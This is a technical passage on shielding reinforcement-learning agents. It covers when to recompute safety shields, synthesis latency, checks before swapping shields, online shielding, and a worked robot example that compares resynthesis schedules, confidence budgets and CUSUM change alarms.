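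The traffic experiments recompute the shield every 500 one-second steps. At a cut-off of 30, computing each MDP shield in the background would make it about 16 steps late, or 3% of the interval. At a cut-off of 9, a game-based synthesis takes longer than the interval, so the next synthesis would be due before the first had finished.

Preparation can shorten the latency. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Its dynamics are known, but the set of states it must avoid keeps changing. In a few minutes before the run, their program computes a separate shield for each safety requirement that might come up. During the run, it combines the shields for the requirements that currently apply:

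1. It keeps only the actions that all of these shields permit.
2. It removes any action that could lead to a state with no permitted actions left.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes.

This took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, while computing each shield from scratch took up to five times as long. The method only works if the possible requirements can be listed in advance. It does not apply directly to a learned MDP, because transition probabilities can change in endless combinations.

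*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* avoids resynthesis. Its shield takes bounds on the unknown quantities as parameters, and the program only tightens these bounds as observations arrive. Someone first has to write a safety model that covers all the values the bounds may take.

### Triggers that fire during a synthesis

Suppose a synthesis takes a minute and a trigger fires every 30 seconds. If the program queues a synthesis for every trigger, each using the counts from that moment, it falls further behind over time. After an hour, it has finished 60 of 120 syntheses, and its newest shield uses counts from half an hour ago. If it instead abandons the running synthesis at every trigger and starts again with fresh counts, no synthesis ever finishes.

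Merging the triggers avoids both problems. If any triggers fire during a synthesis, the program records that at least one has fired, lets the synthesis finish and starts using the resulting shield. It then freezes the latest counts and starts one new synthesis, which covers all the triggers since the last freeze. The data behind any trigger reach the shield within two latencies, at most one for the running synthesis and one for the next.

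Abandoning the synthesis makes sense if a change alarm, or a transition that the designer had ruled out, shows that the frozen data are wrong. The program should then restart with corrected data. If it holds any further alarms until the new synthesis ends and then handles them together, repeated alarms can't prevent that synthesis from finishing.

### Checking the result before the swap

A shield computed from an unrepresentative sample can permit dangerous actions, and testing it on the same sample will not reveal the error. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the data in two. The shield keeps the agent inside a safe set, which is a set of states where the agent can, with high probability, remain for a given number of steps. The program uses one part of the data to search for a larger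 safe set and the other part to test the result.

The new shield takes effect only if it passes the test and its safe set contains the old safe set. Its permissions come from the test data, because the guarantee applies to a set the program chose before seeing those data. With confidence η, a set that passes is safe in the intended sense.

A parallel process can collect the test data while the agent continues to learn. It needs its own copy of the environment, fresh resets and a fixed policy, which are easy to provide in a simulator but hard to provide with a physical robot. The chance of error also grows with repeated updates. If each test has a 1% chance of a wrong acceptance, the chance of at least one in 20 updates can approach 20%. The program can divide the total allowed error chance among the planned updates, as it does for confidence intervals.

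If the new safe set must contain the old one, the shield's safe set can never shrink. This requirement suits a fixed environment in which the first shield was cautious, but after a harmful change it would rule out the stricter shield that the agent needs.

A faster check for an MDP shield uses the observations that arrived during synthesis. The program recomputes the safety probability of every action that the new shield permits, using the live counts and the stored values of the next states. This takes one sum per action. If an action no longer meets the limit, the program can keep it blocked until the next synthesis. The check is weakest for newly permitted actions, because the agent has little recent data on them.

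### Swapping at once or at the next reset

Swapping shields immediately applies the new permissions up to one episode sooner than waiting for the next reset, but it can leave the agent in a state where the new shield permits nothing and only the fallback remains. Waiting avoids this and takes half an episode on average. With 100-step episodes and a new shield every 1,000 episodes, the wait is about 50 steps out of 100,000, so there is little reason to swap earlier. The traffic-light shields have no reset to wait for, but they either pass a command on or replace it, so an action is always available after an immediate swap.

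Systems that run for a long time without a reset can use a rule from Corsi and colleagues. Their robot keeps its old shield until the program finds a new one that can guarantee safety from the robot's current state. The old shield still works in the meantime because the program treats everything outside the robot's sensor range as unsafe, so the robot can always stay within the area it has already seen. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has a safe action if the obstacles do not move. A system with an MDP shield could follow the same rule by switching to the new shield only when the agent reaches a state where that shield permits an action without using the fallback.

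If a robust shield's intervals have only narrowed, the new shield blocks no action that the old one allowed, so the program can install it in the middle of an episode without leaving the agent with no allowed action.

After a change alarm, swapping to the new shield immediately is usually better. The old shield may still permit the action that caused the alarm, while the new shield ranks the actions by the corrected data even if it has to use its fallback.

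### Analysing only the next decision

Online shielding avoids computing a complete shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a service robot that drives along a corridor and has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. The program uses this time to analyse the actions available at the next junction:

1. When the agent enters the corridor, the program builds a small MDP of everything that can happen on the way to the junction and for h steps after it, including the movements of other agents.
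2. For each action at the junction, it computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state.
3. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the actions that are too risky.

The researchers tested this in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors while avoiding collisions. They timed 200 analyses for each horizon. Every analysis took less than a second for horizons up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes.

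For comparison, a complete shield with a horizon of only 10 steps took about six hours to compute in a similar earlier study. With online shielding and a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent lost no games to collisions during training. Afterwards, with the shield still in place, it won 96 of 100 games, while an unshielded agent won 54.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only if the analysis takes less time on average than the agent has between decisions. Even then, the time for a single analysis has no guaranteed maximum, so the agent must be able to wait or do something else that is safe if one takes too long. If the agent must decide at every step, as the drone does on its grid, there is almost no time for the analysis, and the small MDP grows quickly.

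The transition probabilities in Snake were given in advance. With a learned model, the program could read the latest counts at the start of each corridor, so the analysis would be only one corridor behind the data. This would remove most of the staleness without a schedule, but it would require a new computation for every decision.

### How much reward the delay costs

Hester and colleagues measured how much an agent loses by acting during the computation. They used mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A sequential program, which finished all its computing before every action, took 1,541 seconds for the first episode with exact planning and 142 seconds with approximate planning. The parallel version took less than 20 seconds. When it acted 25 or 100 times per second, it earned less reward in the first few episodes but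 needed at most five extra episodes to learn the task. At 10 actions per second, it did not differ significantly from the sequential program with approximate planning.

The parallel program also ran on a real car, where it chose pedal movements 20 times per second. After 18 episodes, or three minutes of driving, it had learned to speed up from 2 to 5 metres per second and hold that speed.

Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study such delays mathematically. One of their examples is a wearable device that has to send its data to another machine for heavy computation. In their model, the data from each episode reach the program only after a random number τ of further episodes, with average E[τ].

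They analyse optimistic learners such as UCRL2. One of their two methods recomputes the policy at a growth factor of 1 + f, with f at most 1, and counts only the visits whose data have arrived. If R is the regret bound without delays, the bound with delays is

(1 + f) · R + H²SA · E[τ] / log(1 + f),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per episode, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

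The delay appears only in the second term, which grows with the number of episodes only through logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode due to the delay tends to zero. At any time, data from only about E[τ] episodes are missing, and once the counts are large, the missing data would hardly change the estimates. The bound for the other method, which updates the policy whenever data arrive, has a similar additive term, but for some learners its first term is also multiplied by √H.

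The second term is too large for its value to be a useful prediction. With 400 states, four actions, 100 steps per episode and f = 1, it is about 23 million for each episode of delay. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step can earn at most one million in 10,000 episodes.

The researchers also ran simulations on chains of 5 to 30 states with average delays of up to 500 episodes. In the longest chain, final regret rose in proportion to the average delay, consistent with the theory. Updating whenever data arrived gave the lowest regret, and a small enough f came close to it. The delay penalty in the bound is larger for smaller f, but in the simulations each episode of delay added less regret when f was smaller. A long delay is therefore not a reason to recompute less often in practice.

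The theorem does not apply directly to shields. It assumes the delays of different episodes are independent, whereas a background synthesis delays whole batches of episodes together. It also assumes the learner may try any action. But the loss from a late robust shield has a similar form. In the earlier example, the current shield allowed a reward of 6 per episode, and a shield computed from all the data would have allowed 8. If the synthesis takes as long as 20 episodes, the latency reduces the total reward by up to 40, however long training continues afterwards.

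### When waiting is safe and when it is not

While a new shield is being computed, the agent can keep using the old one if that shield is robust and the environment is fixed. Apart from its fallback, such a shield stays sound however old it is, so the agent loses only reward by waiting. The agent can't rely on the old shield if the environment has changed, or if new data show that a point-estimate or optimistic shield permits an action whose risk is above the limit. Suppose the risk of hitting the wall has risen to 30% and the old shield still permits the route. If the drone flies it 20 times before the new shield is ready, about six of those flights will hit the wall.

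Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested a way to protect the agent in the meantime. A quadrotor drone learned to follow a changing target height close to the floor. A learning controller flew it freely inside a computed safe set, and a safety controller took over at the edge. The safe set depended on bounds for the disturbance, which the program learned in flight. The disturbance is the part of the acceleration that the model did not explain.

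The first safe set allowed for a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. After 10 seconds of flight, the program estimated new bounds and computed a second safe set, which took about two seconds. The quadrotor kept flying under the first set and switched to the second at about 12 seconds.

The second safe set was too permissive because it was based on so little data. A quick check between syntheses limited the danger. It used all the data so far to compute the probability that the disturbance at the current state lay within the bounds used to compute the current safe set. This probability was 95% when a new set took effect. Whenever it fell below a threshold, the safety controller took over, which repeatedly kept the quadrotor from descending. A third set, computed from the first 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first, and the quadrotor could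 then follow its target again.

In another experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor and did not recompute the safe set. The quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed air when it used the check, but hit the ground repeatedly without it. The check gives only a local guarantee, but it needs no synthesis, so it can respond long before a new safe set is ready.

The program can keep a stricter version of an MDP shield ready in the same way. Each synthesis already computes a safety probability for every action, so the program can compare these probabilities with a second, lower risk limit with almost no extra computation. In the drone example, the old upper bound on the risk of flying north was 7.2%. The normal limit of 10% permits the flight, but a reserve limit of 5% blocks it. If the program switches to the reserve shield at the first alarm, the drone avoids the six collisions,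 as long as the cell offers a safer action.

The reserve shield still uses the old model, so it would permit a route whose estimated risk was 1% before the wind changed. Its fallback would permit flying north if every other action looked worse. The program should therefore also block the actions the alarm concerns, including those in other cells exposed to the same wind.

The repair method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* pauses the agent during synthesis, which is an option only if standing still is safe. In Hester and colleagues' driving task, the pedals stayed where they were while a sequential program was computing, so the car kept accelerating or braking. The designer should model pausing as an action with its own risk, and the agent should pause only in states where that risk is within the limit.

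## One small example under every schedule

This example and its numbers are made up. Once per episode, a robot reaches a fork where it can take a shortcut, which fails with probability 0.02, or a detour, which earns less reward but which the designer knows is safe. A robust shield permits the shortcut if its estimated failure probability plus the Hoeffding margin is at most 0.05, with δ = 0.01. Because the detour is always available, the shield never needs its fallback.

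Each trip along the shortcut gives one sample. To keep the arithmetic simple, the estimate always equals its expected value, and the program tracks only the shortcut's count. The shortcut needs only one interval because it has only two outcomes, and an interval for the probability of one also determines the interval for the other (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, *What Are the Odds?*, 2024).

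The estimate is 0.02, so the margin may be at most 0.03. This requires

N ≥ ln(2/0.01) / (2 · 0.03²) = 2,943.5,

so the shortcut first qualifies at 2,944 samples.

### When each schedule permits the shortcut

The first shield, computed from no data, blocks the shortcut. Not counting that one, the schedules work out as follows:

- **Every 1,000 samples:** the third synthesis, at 3,000 samples, permits the shortcut. Over 100,000 samples there are 100 syntheses.
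- **Doubling:** the program computes shields at 1, 2, 4, 8 samples and so on. The thirteenth, at 4,096, permits the shortcut, and there are 17 in total.
- **Growth factor of 1.1:** each epoch lasts until the count has risen by at least 10%, rounded up to a whole sample. The shield computed at 2,756 samples still blocks the shortcut and the next, at 3,032, permits it. That is the 66th synthesis, out of 102 in total.
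- **Verdict trigger:** the program checks the limit after every sample and computes a new shield only when the answer changes. It does so once, at 2,944.

The growth factor of 1.1 needs about as many syntheses as the fixed interval, but 54 of them happen in the first 1,000 samples. None of those can permit the shortcut, because even with a perfect record, the margin takes 1,060 samples to fall to 0.05. If the program waits for 1,060 samples before its first resynthesis, 48 syntheses remain under the growth factor of 1.1 and 6 under doubling, and the shield permits the shortcut no later than it would without the wait.

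### Paying for repeated checks

Each synthesis behind these figures uses a fresh δ = 0.01, which does not give 99% confidence in all the shields together. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found the same mistake in most earlier work on estimating an MDP's behaviour from repeated rounds of sampling, where it invalidates the correctness proofs. Of the four schedules, the verdict trigger is the most exposed to this mistake because it checks after every sample.

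For the other three, the program can divide δ by the number of syntheses planned for 100,000 samples. The shield then permits the shortcut at 6,000 samples under the fixed schedule and at 5,913 with a growth factor of 1.1. Doubling divides δ by only 17, but the upper bound at 4,096 samples is 5.15%, just over the limit, so the shield blocks the shortcut until 8,192. The verdict trigger fires at 4,921 with the averaged interval described earlier, which holds at every count.

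The program can divide δ equally only if it knows when the run will end. Otherwise, it can give each synthesis a smaller share than the last, but Kueffner and colleagues prove that the shares must not shrink too fast. Suppose each synthesis gets half the share of the one before. Under the fixed schedule, the shield then permits the shortcut at 5,000 samples, earlier than with equal shares. But the margin never falls below about 1.9 percentage points, however long the run lasts, so the shield could never permit a shortcut with a 4% risk.

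In this example, reusing δ would do almost no harm. Hoeffding's margin is so wide for rare failures that the shield would permit a shortcut with a 5% risk only if the risk estimate were more than seven standard deviations too low. The mistake matters more with tighter intervals.

### Where the samples come from

While the shield blocks the shortcut, only random exploration can provide samples of it. Suppose the robot explores on 5% of its visits to the fork, as in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, and then chooses between the two actions with equal probability, regardless of the shield. It then takes the shortcut on 2.5% of visits, or once in 40. Collecting the 2,944 samples takes 117,760 visits, and about 59 of the 2,944 shortcut trips fail.

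The differences between schedules also grow by a factor of 40. With δ reused, the fixed schedule permits the shortcut after 120,000 visits, and the doubling schedule permits it after about 164,000. Exploring on 20% of visits instead of 5% would save about 88,000 of the first 118,000 visits, twice as many as switching from doubling to the fixed schedule. The robot would have the same 59 failures on the shortcut sooner, but it would also make more random moves everywhere else.

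A program that counted visits instead of samples and recomputed the shield every 1,000 visits would gain 25 samples each time, and the first 117 of its 118 syntheses would leave the shortcut blocked. A run of 10,000 episodes would end with 250 samples. Even the default intervals of Brorholt and colleagues, which narrow faster, would need 317 samples, or 12,680 visits, to unblock the shortcut.

If exploration obeys the shield, the count stays at zero and the shortcut never opens under any schedule.

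The doubling rule can fail in the same way even when exploration ignores the shield. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence* (2019) prints pseudocode for UCRL2 in which the test at each step checks the count of the action that the current policy would choose. This makes no difference for UCRL2, which always takes that action. But a shielded robot's policy never chooses a blocked shortcut, so a program that copied the test would ignore every sample from exploration. The program has to check the count of the action the robot took.

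### When the shortcut becomes dangerous

Suppose the shield has permitted the shortcut, and after 10,000 samples the failure probability jumps from 0.02 to 0.10. If the program pools old and new data, the estimate after N total samples is 0.10 − 800/N. With δ = 0.01 at every synthesis, the upper bound rises above 0.05 at N = 12,379.

The verdict trigger therefore blocks the shortcut 2,379 samples after the jump, by which time about 238 trips have failed. The fixed schedule still permits the shortcut at 12,000 samples, where the bound is 4.8%, and blocks it at 13,000, after 300 failures. Only 62 of those failures come from waiting for the next synthesis, and the old data cause the rest. With a growth factor of 1.1, the shield blocks the shortcut at 12,680 samples, after 268 failures. The doubling schedule computes one shield at 8,192 samples and the next at 16,384, which is 6,384 samples and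 about 638 failures after the jump.

Keeping only the overlap of successive intervals helps in a fixed environment but makes the shield slower to respond to a change. The upper bound at 10,000 samples was 3.6%, and the overlap can never rise above it. The shield therefore keeps permitting the shortcut until the new interval lies entirely above the old bound and no overlap is left. On the fixed schedule, this happens at 16,000 samples, after 600 failures instead of 300. An empty overlap is a clear sign that the environment has changed, provided the program checks for it.

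**A CUSUM alarm.** A CUSUM test tuned to this change adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 to its sum for each failed trip and subtracts 0.085 for each successful one. After the jump, the sum rises by an average of 0.084 per trip. The alarm threshold is ln(10,000) = 9.21, so the test takes about 9.21/0.084 = 110 trips to raise the alarm, and about 11 of those trips fail. A bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) puts the average delay at no more than 146 trips.

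No other test with equally rare false alarms could do much better. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the output of language models, explains why. Each sample after the change supplies a fixed average amount of evidence, here 0.084, and a test that raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 samples has to accumulate ln(10,000) before it stops.

The alarm alone does not protect the robot. With all 10,110 samples, the estimate is 2.1% and the upper bound is 3.7%, so the recomputed shield still permits the shortcut. If the program keeps only the 110 samples since the jump, the estimate is 10% and the upper bound is 25.5%, so the new shield blocks the shortcut.

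Discarding the data would block the shortcut even if the alarm were false, because 110 samples without a failure still give an upper bound of 15.5%. The robot would then need another 2,944 samples, or about 118,000 visits, to reopen the shortcut. The threshold of ln(10,000) guarantees only that false alarms are at least 10,000 samples apart on average, so one could easily come before the jump. A threshold of ln(1,000,000) raises this minimum to a million samples and delays the real alarm to about 164 samples and 16 failures. The five extra failures are worth accepting because false alarms become much rarer.

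**Restarts without an alarm.** For an environment that changes a known number of times, Jaksch and colleagues discard all data at preset steps. With one change, the restarts come at steps i³/4, for i = 1, 2, 3, … If each sample counts as one step, the restarts nearest the jump are at 9,826 and 10,719. Periods around the jump last only about 900 samples, and the robust shield needs at least 2,944 to permit the shortcut. The first period that long starts after about 62,500 samples. Until then, the robot would avoid the 10% risk on the shortcut only because the shield had never permitted it to go that way.

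### Adding a synthesis latency

Suppose that the synthesis that changes the verdict takes as much time as collecting 500 samples. The new shield then permits the shortcut 500 samples later. After the jump, the same delay adds 50 failures, which raises the total by 8% for doubling and from 11 to 61 for CUSUM. If the program blocks the shortcut as soon as the CUSUM alarm sounds, without waiting for the new shield, the total stays at 11.

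The table shows the results. The number of syntheses is calculated assuming that the risk stays at 0.02 for all 100,000 samples. The last column shows when the shield permits the shortcut if the intervals must hold simultaneously at all syntheses.

| Schedule | Shortcut permitted at sample | Syntheses by then | Syntheses in 100,000 samples | Samples from jump to block | Failures from jump to block | Failures with latency | Permitted at, with joint guarantee |
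|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 samples | 3,000 | 3 | 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 350 | 6,000 |
| Doubling | 4,096 | 13 | 17 | 6,384 | 638 | 688 | 8,192 |
| Growth factor of 1.1 | 3,032 | 66 | 102 | 2,680 | 268 | 318 | 5,913 |
| Verdict trigger | 2,944 | 1 | 1 | 2,379 | 238 | 288 | 4,921 |
| CUSUM, old data discarded | – | – | – | about 110 | 11 | 61 | – |

CUSUM has no entries for opening the shortcut because it only detects changes. It has to run alongside one of the other schedules.

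If every synthesis took 500 samples, the early triggers would overlap. Before the shortcut opened, a program that merged them would compute 7 shields instead of 66 under the growth factor of 1.1, and 5 instead of 13 under doubling. The shortcut would open within 100 samples of the simple sum.

In practice, a synthesis takes a certain amount of time, however many samples arrive meanwhile. If it lasts for 500 visits to the fork, a blocked shortcut gains only 12 or 13 samples, so the delay hardly matters for opening it. Once the shortcut is open and the robot prefers it, 500 visits bring nearly 490 samples and, after the jump, about 49 failures.

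### Which results depend on the chosen numbers

The fixed schedule permits the shortcut before the doubling schedule does only because Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples. With the Clopper–Pearson intervals used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shortcut qualifies after about 320 samples. If both schedules reuse δ, the doubling schedule then permits it at 512 and the fixed schedule at 1,000.

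One of the methods that Kueffner and colleagues describe gives an interval for a single probability that is valid at every count. In its simplest form, the shield permits the shortcut once

(N + 1) × (probability of exactly this many failures in N trips if the true risk were 5%) ≤ 0.01.

With 15 failures in 750 trips, the left side is about 0.009. The shortcut qualifies after about 740 samples, and it becomes available between 740 and 1,024 samples, depending on the schedule, while the joint guarantee still holds. This saves several thousand samples under every schedule, far more than changing the schedule saves in the last column of the table. In tests by Kueffner and colleagues, their program needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best program, partly because of better intervals.

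With a narrower interval, the shield takes longer to block the shortcut after the jump, because the pooled estimate has to rise further before the upper bound passes the limit. With this interval, the fixed schedule blocks the shortcut after 400 failures instead of the 300 in the table.

In real runs, chance affects the estimate and so when the shield permits the shortcut. At 3,000 samples, the shield permits it only if at most 60 trips have failed. Since 60 is exactly the expected number, this would happen in only about 53% of runs, and most of the others would permit the shortcut at 4,000. Doubling permits it at 4,096 in about 98% of runs, so the gap between the two schedules shrinks from 1,096 samples to 96 in nearly half of all runs. The verdict trigger would also compute more than one shield, since a real estimate can cross the limit several times.

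If the jump came after 16,000 samples instead of 10,000, the shield would block the shortcut after 500 failures under the fixed schedule and after about 1,680 under the doubling schedule. The CUSUM delay would not change.

**The size of the jump.** If the risk rose only to 0.06, the fixed schedule would take 9,000 samples and 540 failures to block the shortcut, and the doubling schedule would take about 22,800 samples and 1,370 failures. The CUSUM test, still tuned to 0.10, would raise the alarm within about 650 samples on average, after about 40 failures. Its sum rises on average only if the new risk is above 0.0503. This threshold nearly matches the shield's limit by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen here, and a designer with a different limit would have to tune the test to it.

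Small changes take much longer to detect. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) illustrates CUSUM with a coin whose chance of one outcome rises from 20% to 25% after 10,000 tosses. By its formulas, a threshold of 6 gives a delay of about 810 tosses but a false alarm roughly every 400 tosses. Raising the threshold to 22 makes false alarms extremely rare but lengthens the delay to about 3,000 tosses. If a shortcut's risk rises this little, a reliable alarm could take as long as the fixed schedule's delay in the table.
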